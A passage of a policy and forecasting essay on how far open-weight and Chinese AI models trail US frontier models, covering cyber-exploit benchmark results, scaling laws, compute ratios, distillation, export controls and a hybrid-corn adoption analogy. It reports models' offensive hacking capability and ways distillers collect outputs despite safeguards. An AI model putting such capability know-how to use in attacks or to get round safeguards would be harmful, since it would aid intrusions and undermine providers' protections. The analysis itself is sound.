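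This may explain what Dborin (2026) found in *Prediction*. On Artificial Analysis's headline index, the lag of open-weight models had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, who works at the AI company Doubleword, didn't believe this trend line. He repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and found an average lag of just under five months, which had hardly changed over the period. He also noted that a large part of the models' total improvement had been in coding.

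Raschka measured the lag on 3 December and found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The comparison is rough because he used a different Artificial Analysis index, but assuming a constant lag gave a better forecast than assuming a shrinking one.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case that the gap is closing. They divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), chose new benchmarks for each, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. The delay was 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agentic era, which fits their claim that it halves with each era.

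The result depends on the starting model, though. Claude Opus 4.5 is the first model of the agentic era in their account, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third. The time taken to catch the first model of an era is also a poor measure of the current lag, because the leaders have usually released better models by then.

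### Kimi K3 in coding and in hacking

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of a model whose lag depends on the task. Cloutier and colleagues combined four benchmarks of software engineering, web research and knowledge work, and say that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5, which was released five weeks earlier. The British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and published a very different result a week after its release in July 2026.

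*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied mainly on two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any commands it chooses on the target (arbitrary code execution). The other test, The Last Ones, is one of AISI's cyber ranges, with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

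The exact ExploitBench percentages below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 could complete the full network attack, but not reliably. It succeeded in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten.

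The institutes called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they estimated its overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so those models could do more in the tests than the public can get them to do. The simulated network had no active defenders.

A large gap in scores doesn't necessarily mean a long lag. Kimi K3 got further in The Last Ones than GLM-5.2, which had matched Claude Opus 4.5, so Kimi K3 was less than eight months behind the leaders on that test. The leaders had also just widened the gap with an unusual jump. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index.

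The same delay produces a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an earlier estimate of eight months. If the follower is six months behind, the leader can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower can at the slower rate, and 2.4 times as long at the faster rate.

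### Why some skills arrive later

One explanation is that followers train for the most closely watched tests. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on similar tasks. They still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, though they attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products. But ExploitBench is also public, and Kimi K3 did badly on it, so a developer must also decide that the skill a public test measures is worth training.

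Z.ai's next model suggests how much that decision matters. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with further training on longer and more varied tasks. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while the two institutes had measured 24.4% for GLM-5.2. If the figures are comparable, Z.ai more than doubled the score in two months without building a new base model. Nobody had independently verified the 54.4% figure when Z.ai announced it.

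There is better evidence that the improvement was real. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting access to such models, so they have some interest in portraying GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But they also cite an assessment in which CAISI ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The coding gains also appear outside Z.ai's own tests. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects.

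GLM-5.3's skills are uneven even within cyber. Z.ai reports that it slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, Mythos 5 led by 78.0% to 54.4%. A single lag for cyber therefore obscures differences between skills, as a single lag for all tasks does.

Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would learn plenty about coding but very little about exploits.

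This explanation is plausible for Kimi K3 but doesn't work well in general. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch's IKEA test, even though nobody blocks questions about furniture. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in cyber than overall. If Z.ai had relied on distillation, blocked outputs should have made the cyber lag longer. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) makes a related objection, using GLM-5.1's cyber skills as his example. He was responding to a White House memorandum that said distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks".

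The testers may also have failed to get the best out of open-weight models. Measured ability depends heavily on such choices. In the Lyptus study, The Decoder reports, GPT-5.3 Codex had a cyber time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, the bigger budget was worth

5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress, which is longer than any lag in the table. AISI says that it made no special effort to optimise open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. It also gave all models the same number of tokens, although a full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. With equal spending, the lag might be shorter.

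Weak testing could easily shift a lag by a month or two. It is much less likely to explain why Kimi K3 fully exploited none of the 41 flaws while the leading models fully exploited 20, because all of these models had generous budgets and Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere. Differences in what developers train for explain more of the evidence than distillation or weak testing does. They also explain why a lag can shrink so quickly once a developer changes its priorities.

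### Forecasting a single skill

Forecasts of a broad average are fairly safe. In Dborin's analysis, the average lag stayed near five months while the lags on individual benchmarks varied, because a follower that is unusually late on one task is often earlier than usual on another. It is reasonable to expect open-weight models to reach the current ECI record in roughly four to seven months, if Epoch doesn't change the mix of tests much.

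A forecast for one skill needs its own estimate, but a single measurement is too noisy to use alone. Partial pooling is a good compromise. Suppose lags on different skills average five months with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a new test of some skill finds a lag of seven months with a standard error of 2. Weighting each number by the inverse of its variance gives

(7/2² + 5/1.5²) / (1/2² + 1/1.5²) ≈ 5.7 months

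The estimate stays closer to the group average because the new measurement is less precise than that average. More tests of the same skill would move the estimate towards that skill's own lag.

Neither method predicts when a follower will first be able to do something dangerous. Kimi K3 was far behind the leaders on average, but it completed a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. In September, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues concluded that models able to build complete exploits had spread beyond the company's restricted release. For network defenders, the first open-weight model that sometimes succeeds matters more than the first one to match Mythos Preview on average, so they should plan for the low end of any estimate of the lag.

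## Does computing power buy every developer the same progress?

Chinese AI models trail American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The most obvious reason is that American companies have far more computing power (compute). If the same amount of compute produced the same progress for every developer, a forecaster could work out each developer's delay from its stock of chips. Researchers study this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its training compute, size or data.

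### A law for each recipe

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give the usual form of such a law. The error L that a language model makes in predicting text falls with training compute C as

L(C) = c / C^γ + h

Researchers fit the constants c, γ and h to their own training runs. The error never falls below h, and γ sets how fast the rest shrinks as compute grows. With γ = 0.05, about the value that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020, ten times as much compute removes 11% of the error above h. Removing 11% of what remains takes another tenfold increase.

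A more detailed version separates the model's number of parameters, N, from the number of tokens in its training data, D:

L(N, D) = a / N^α + b / D^β + e, with C ≈ 6ND

For a compute budget C, the error is lowest when model size N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the amount of training data D is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted exponents α and β therefore determine how a developer should divide additional compute between a larger model and more data.

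Two well-known teams disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with as much compute as DeepMind had used for the older Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much training text, and it did better on most tests.

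Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which determines how the steps of training shrink over a run. Kaplan's team had used a schedule of one length for runs of different lengths, which distorted the results of the shorter ones. The fitted constants therefore describe a particular combination of architecture, dataset and training method. Two companies with equal compute should expect different results if they differ in these.

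### Twenty-one families on one scale

A typical scaling study covers one model family, a set of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. Ruan and colleagues wanted a law that covered many families without the expense of training any models. They collected 77 open models from 21 families, including some specialised for code and some trained on synthetic text, and compared their scores on eight benchmarks.

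Their method, principal component analysis, looks for the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination is roughly an average of all the tests and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises mathematics and code, the third programming, and together the three account for 97%. For each family f, Ruan and colleagues then related a model's capability S to its training compute:

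S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

The slope θ_f measures how much capability a family gains each time its compute is multiplied by a given factor, and ν_f sets its starting level. A straight line fits well within each family (R² above 0.9), but the lines differ between families, so models trained with the same compute can differ in capability. The relation between general capability and performance on harder tasks is shared across families. Two models from different families with the same capability scores should therefore do about equally well on a new task, even if one took several times as much compute to train.

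Ruan and colleagues tested this second relation by fitting it to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicting the results of the other 30. They chose tasks on which earlier researchers had seen models suddenly start to succeed at a certain size. Capability scores gave much more accurate predictions than compute did. In May 2024 they also published forecasts for models that did not exist yet, which held up on 20 later models, including Llama 3.1-405B. These forecasts are better evidence than a good fit to old data, because the researchers could not have adjusted the formula to suit the results.

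The evidence for straight lines within families is weaker because each family has few models. The 77 models are split among 21 families, an average of fewer than four each, and a line can fit so few points well even if the true relation is curved. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on a parabola, but a straight line fitted to them has an R² of 0.98.

The compute a less efficient model family needs to match another also depends on whether the two differ in starting level or in slope. If only the starting levels differ, it always needs the same multiple of the other's compute, but if its slope is lower, the multiple grows with scale. Suppose two families perform equally at 10²³ operations of training compute, but one gains 10 points from each tenfold increase and the other gains 8. At 10²⁵ operations, the second family is 4 points behind and needs about three times as much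 compute to catch up. At 10²⁷, it is 8 points behind and needs ten times as much.

### Reasoning models

The formula C ≈ 6ND counts only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Reasoning models also go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and developers reward them for success. American companies now use more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A law fitted to models from 2023 and early 2024 therefore leaves out much of the compute that developers now use.

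Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale does include reasoning models, fitted a similar equation in 2025:

capability = k ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues could estimate k for only three model families, all from Meta: 0.18 for the original LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. The frontier rises 0.55 units a year on this scale, so a tenfold increase in compute matched about nine months of frontier progress for the original LLaMA, ten for LLaMA 2 and six for LLaMA 3.1. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but could not find a reason to exclude it.

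If the figure is right, the return on compute varied by a factor of 1.7 between generations of one company's models. None of the three families includes a reasoning model, so this test doesn't show whether compute yields the same progress for reasoning models.

A rough comparison of two reasoning models suggests that developers' training recipes still differ a lot. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. With Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168, a tenfold difference in compute should be worth about 9 points on the ECI. R1 came out less than two months after o1 and scored only about 3 points lower. If the guess about o1 is right, DeepSeek got roughly five times as much out of each unit of compute as OpenAI did. Epoch AI also thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4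 were probably inefficient for their size.

### From compute to months

To convert a compute advantage into time, suppose that the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, that both sides' compute grows by a factor g each year, and that better methods make it a times as productive each year. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, then grows by g × a a year, and the lag in years is

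T = ln R / (ln g + ln a)

A developer with 16 times a rival's compute is about 21 months ahead (ln 16 / ln 5 ≈ 1.7 years) if both sides' compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't change. If efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the leader passed the follower's current level only about 12 months ago. Stanford HAI reports that the total computing power available for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If each side's compute grew at that rate, the lead would be 28 months without the efficiency gains and between 14 and 15 months with them.

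The formula assumes that both sides adopt each new method on the same day. If the follower adopts methods m years late, the lag becomes

T = (ln R + m ln a) / (ln g + ln a)

If the leader has 16 times the follower's compute, then under the faster growth rates, learning of new methods six months late lengthens the follower's lag from 12.3 months to 14.7. The lag grows by less than six months because the follower's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

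The lag stays constant as long as the compute ratio R does, and it changes slowly when R changes. If American compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute fourfold, R would rise by a quarter every year, but the lag would grow by only one month a year. Release dates alone can move a measured lag by several months, so a nearly steady lag is weak evidence that R is steady.

### How fast does catching up get cheaper?

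The estimate that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 paper, also led by Ho, on the first stage of training between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues' newer central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Most of that uncertainty comes from k. If extra compute adds little, as the LLaMA 3.1 figure implies, better methods must account for more of the observed progress.

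*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate. For each capability level, the author took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the fall in compute over time. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using subjective weights was 60-fold. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

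These numbers are higher partly because they measure how quickly the computing power needed to reach an already achieved level falls, whereas the older estimate is meant to capture general improvements in methods. A follower can train on a stronger model's answers, and the calculation includes the follower's small training run but not the large run that produced the stronger model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay thinks it overestimates catch-up progress for this and other reasons but agrees that threefold is too low.

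At 16-fold efficiency growth, the lead from 16 times the compute falls from 12 months to less than eight, and at 60-fold growth it falls to less than six months. But high estimates of catch-up already include distillation, so a forecaster who uses one and then subtracts several more months for distillation counts it twice.

### Thirteen months without distillation?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made the best-known attempt to separate the effects of compute and distillation. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on the historical relation between compute and capability, this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, says IFP took that relation from the ECI.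 IFP then estimates, largely from DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1, that distillation reduces the lead by 6.5 months.

A 16-fold increase in 13 months means that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, close to the 15-fold rate above. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that 16 times the compute gives a shorter lead of 7 to 12 months, depending on which of their three values of k is used, with a central estimate of 10. If the central estimate is right, distillation has recovered only three or four months, since the measured lag is six or seven.

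The ratio of 16 is also uncertain. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put 74% of the world's high-end AI compute in the United States and 14% in China, a ratio of just over 5. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a ratio of 10 and converts it into a lead of one to two years. The table shows the lead in months for each ratio, assuming compute grows fivefold a year.

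| Efficiency growth per year | 16 times the compute | 10 times | 5.3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17 | 12 |
| 3-fold | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 6-fold | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 16-fold | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 60-fold | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Six of the combinations give a lead of six to eight months, about what Epoch measures. With threefold efficiency growth, the Federal Reserve's ratio implies that compute explains the whole lag and distillation has not reduced it, while IFP's ratio implies that something has shortened the lag by five months. The measured lag is consistent with both ratios, so it can't be used to tell which is right.

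IFP's ratio seems more relevant, because the Federal Reserve counted capacity by country. A country's total includes chips that AI developers never use, and it misses chips that its companies rent abroad. But neither ratio shows how much compute went into the best models. Epoch AI says most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments.

If distillation recovers half the lead, as claimed, then for a developer with a 16-fold compute disadvantage it is like having four times as many chips, since 4 × 4 = 16. 80,000 Hours makes the same comparison. Epoch AI reached a similar view from other evidence, guessing that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times reports. His estimate may not be independent of IFP's, since he co-authored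 its report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026).

IFP's 13-month estimate is based on compute alone, so it already assumes that Chinese and American labs have equally good methods. This helps explain why subtracting 6.5 months for distillation gives almost exactly the measured lag, which seems to leave little room for anything else Chinese labs learn from American ones. In reality a follower gets some methods late. If China could neither distil American models nor read about American methods, it would therefore be more than 13 months behind, and ChinaTalk suspects that China's total gain from following the United States is larger than 6.5 months.

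### What followers can copy

In principle, a developer with little compute can invent better methods than its rivals. Having less compute may encourage this, since a failed experiment wastes less when the training run is small. DeepSeek's new attention mechanism, for example, saved a good deal of compute. But testing ideas also takes compute, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google produced most of the largest advances, including modern language models and reasoning. It expects labs with more compute to innovate at least as fast as those with less.

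Copying methods is a more reliable way to keep up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Leading labs benefit from both routes too, because they read open research and hire from smaller rivals. And a lab that learned a new method on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to find out what works.

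Followers can also save money by waiting for the price of training material to fall. Leading labs pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which they train models. ChinaTalk says that vendors often sell the same material to more buyers months later, at a far lower price.

Distillation is the most powerful route, at least for specific skills. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The practice is not always adversarial. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only part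 of the method.

Epoch AI also compiled results for R1 and for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Active parameters are the parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
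| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores almost as high as R1 on MATH but nearly a third lower on the science questions. Estimates of how much compute distillation saves therefore depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of more than a hundred on MATH. IFP's factor of four has to be an average over skills, and distillation works much better for some skills than for others.

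It is also unclear how much Chinese companies have gained from distillation in practice. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from Claude in five months. It says distillation and loopholes in export rules explain why China is close behind, but it competes with these companies and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined earlier accusations. It found that distillation can help developers catch up much faster, but that the actual effect of the campaigns in question was "very mixed". Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3.

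Distillation also affects the shape of the follower's curve. If the leader stopped improving, a company that relies on its own compute would keep going, but one that mainly copies the leader's models would soon run out of new material, so its curve would be a delayed version of the leader's. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake Claude, but The Information reported that he imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House.

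### Chips from abroad

Followers can also use the leader's hardware. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. IFP puts the American lead at only 16 times because Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips. IFP expects these chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

Renting is the largest of these channels, and most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. ByteDance also runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rents from the American company Oracle. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take the model home.

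A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this channel. Operators of data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February, to get one. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

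A company that stayed below the threshold could not train a current flagship model in a reasonable time on one such arrangement. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that in training. At that rate, 750 H100s would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for R1, a model from January 2025.

The lag grows with the share of compute a developer loses. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, losing half its chips sets a developer back ln 2 / ln 15 of a year, or about three months, and losing two-thirds sets it back about five. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall, though the company is trying to rent more in Europe and plans to ask Chinese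 chipmakers about their processors. DeepSeek is less exposed because, according to Tom's Hardware, it is already moving its software to Huawei's chips.

### Defences against distillation

American companies have also made their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data as a result. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in less than 1%. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts at copying expensive.

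If a developer can collect 90% less data from another developer's model, the benefit of training on that data may fall by less than 90%. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 needs about 4 billion tokens and says that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, still more than the R1 estimate, but a 99% cut would leave it with 1 billion, which is less. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and outputs as training data.

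Coding skill is particularly hard to protect. ChinaTalk explains that a company can hide a model's reasoning but not the actions it takes on a customer's computer, such as editing files and running tests. Those actions are useful training data because a developer can check whether the resulting code works. If the defences succeed for other skills, Chinese models could fall further behind in most of them while staying close in coding, where open-weight models already have some of their shortest lags.

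The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be an early sign that defences against distillation matter. Z.ai had planned to release the model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, and a source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. Z.ai was already behind when the new compute rule took effect, so the rule can hardly explain the initial delay. According to another source, the safeguards have also slowed Moonshot's development, and the company has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and flagship models often run late for ordinary reasons. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 in late November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

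### If the causes change

In April 2026, Epoch AI explained the steady lag by saying that the compute gap had probably not changed much either. But it added that export controls and America's huge new data centres could widen that gap in the near term. It also warned that richer labs could use their AI models to speed up their own research, which would increase their lead even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

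The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the lag could grow. If distillation is equivalent to having four times as much compute, losing it completely would add about six months. New Chinese models would be no better than the previous ones for half a year, and progress would then continue at the old rate. A developer that also lost half of its compute would fall another three months behind, because each halving of compute adds the same delay. Together, these losses would increase a seven-month lag to about 16 months.

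This is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The defences don't block all copying, Google's and Meta's models are still available to copy, and Chinese companies may find other chips. Judging by the Federal Reserve's ratio, distillation may never have contributed much, so losing it would make little difference. A forecast for 2027 should therefore allow more room for a lag above seven months than for one below it. Existing rental contracts can run until mid-February without a licence and training takes months, so the rule will hardly affect Chinese models before the spring.

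## Did earlier technologies spread along one curve everywhere?

AI use is too recent to show whether all countries will end up on the same adoption curve, but several earlier technologies have nearly complete histories. The classic case is hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred plants and which usually yields more than traditional corn. American farmers planted it on about 0.1% of their corn land in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960, according to Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*. Plotted by year, the national share forms a neat S. The curves for individual states have the same general shape but very different dates, speeds and final levels.

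### One shape, three parameters

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 31 states and 132 smaller farming districts within them. He described each curve by its ceiling K, its speed r (which he called the slope) and its start date. He defined the start date as the date an area reached 10% of its ceiling, because a logistic curve never reaches zero and so has no starting point.

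Taking logarithms turns the logistic formula into a straight line:

ln(P / (K − P)) = r(t − t₀)

P is the share in year t, and t₀ is the midpoint. Iowa is a convenient example because its ceiling is 100%. Hybrids covered 6% of the state's corn land in 1935 and 90% in 1940, so the left-hand side rose from ln(0.06/0.94) = −2.75 to ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Dividing the increase of 4.95 by five years gives an r of about 0.99. Griliches got 1.02 by fitting the line to all the years in which the share was between roughly 5% and 95% of the ceiling.

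The table gives his results for six states. The last column is the number of years an area takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, calculated as 4.4/r, where r is the slope.

| State | Start date | Slope | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1935.7 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Wisconsin | 1936.5 | 0.69 | 91% | 6.4 |
| Kentucky | 1940.1 | 0.59 | 90% | 7.4 |
| Kansas | 1940.4 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
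| Louisiana | 1944.9 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Alabama | 1947.8 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Across all 31 states, the start dates span about twelve years, the slopes run from 0.34 to 1.02, and the ceilings run from 53% to 100%. A common curve with a delay would have forecast Alabama badly. Iowa's curve, moved 12 years later to match Alabama's start, reaches 90% in early 1952, when Alabama's own curve was at 40%.

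The logistic curve fit well. The straight line used to estimate it accounted for at least 89% of the variation in every state, and usually for more than 95%. But Griliches gave several reasons to be cautious about this result. He had left out the two ends of each curve, where percentage errors are largest. He chose the logistic over another S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution, only because it was simpler, since the two barely differ over the usual range. The data may also have been smoothed before he got them. He summed up the government's instructions to state statisticians as "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." After reading the statisticians' correspondence, he decided that any smoothing had not mattered much.

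Even if a logistic curve fits each state well, one may not fit the whole country, because the sum of several logistic curves is not usually logistic. Adding up areas that start at different times also produces a flatter curve than most of them have individually. Missouri's slope was 0.57 for the whole state, but eight of its nine districts had steeper slopes, three of them about twice as steep. For the same reason, a worldwide adoption curve can rise more slowly than a typical country's.

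### What made the curves differ

Griliches explained all three parameters by profit. Start dates depended mainly on seed companies. A hybrid bred for Iowa would not do well in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each climate, and companies went first to places where they could sell a lot of seed. When he grouped districts by start year, the groups with more corn per acre of farmland tended to have started earlier (a correlation of −0.82). The correlation was weaker across individual districts (−0.55), so corn density did not predict the start date in any one district well.

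The slope depended on farmers, who switched sooner where they stood to gain more. Hybrids raised yields by perhaps 20% everywhere, which means eight extra bushels an acre on land that yields 40 but only four on land that yields 20. The yield before hybrids arrived and the number of corn acres per farm together explained about two-thirds of the differences in speed between states. In one version of the calculation, a state with farms of the same size as another's but twice the yield adopted hybrids nearly 60% faster. The same two variables explained 71% of the variation in ceilings between states. In areas where corn did badly, some farmers would never have recovered the cost of the seed.

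If this account is right, a forecaster could estimate a region's curve from its economics before anyone there adopts the technology. But Griliches's measurements of profit were unreliable. He had three sources on how much better hybrids were, and when he compared their estimates for several states, he found no relationship between them. He therefore relied partly on the old yields instead.

Sutch disputes the profit explanation for the first few years. Meyers and Rhode (2021) quote his arithmetic in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*. Hybrid seed in Iowa cost $6 a bushel during the Depression, and a bushel planted two acres, so the seed cost $3 an acre. With corn selling at 32 cents a bushel, a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to break even, but Iowa's field tests showed gains of four to six.

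Sutch attributes early adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose secretary, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. Many more farmers then switched to hybrids after the droughts of 1934 and 1936, because at least one hybrid had coped well with the dry weather.

Meyers and Rhode note that the list price exaggerates the farmer's risk, because some sellers supplied enough seed for half a field and took their payment out of the extra yield. But they also criticise Griliches for ignoring seed prices. Hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much as ordinary seed in the late 1930s but only 1.8 times by the mid-1950s, so farmers in the South, who got hybrids later, faced a different choice from Iowa's first adopters.

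Sutch's case is strongest for the years before 1937, when hybrids covered only a small part of the Corn Belt. It weakens the explanation of why Iowa later adopted hybrids faster than Alabama less. It also shows a limit of any curve whose only input is the date. A drought or a publicity campaign can bring adoption forward in one region and not in another, and a forecaster couldn't predict this from the earlier data. Looking back on this work, Griliches described time in his logistic curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve takes the passage of time as given and doesn't explain what drives adoption.

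### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Griliches chose each ceiling by eye. He plotted the data on special graph paper, tried different values of K, and kept the one that made the points look straight. This works reasonably well when adoption is nearly complete. Early on it is hopeless, because the curve is still close to an exponential:

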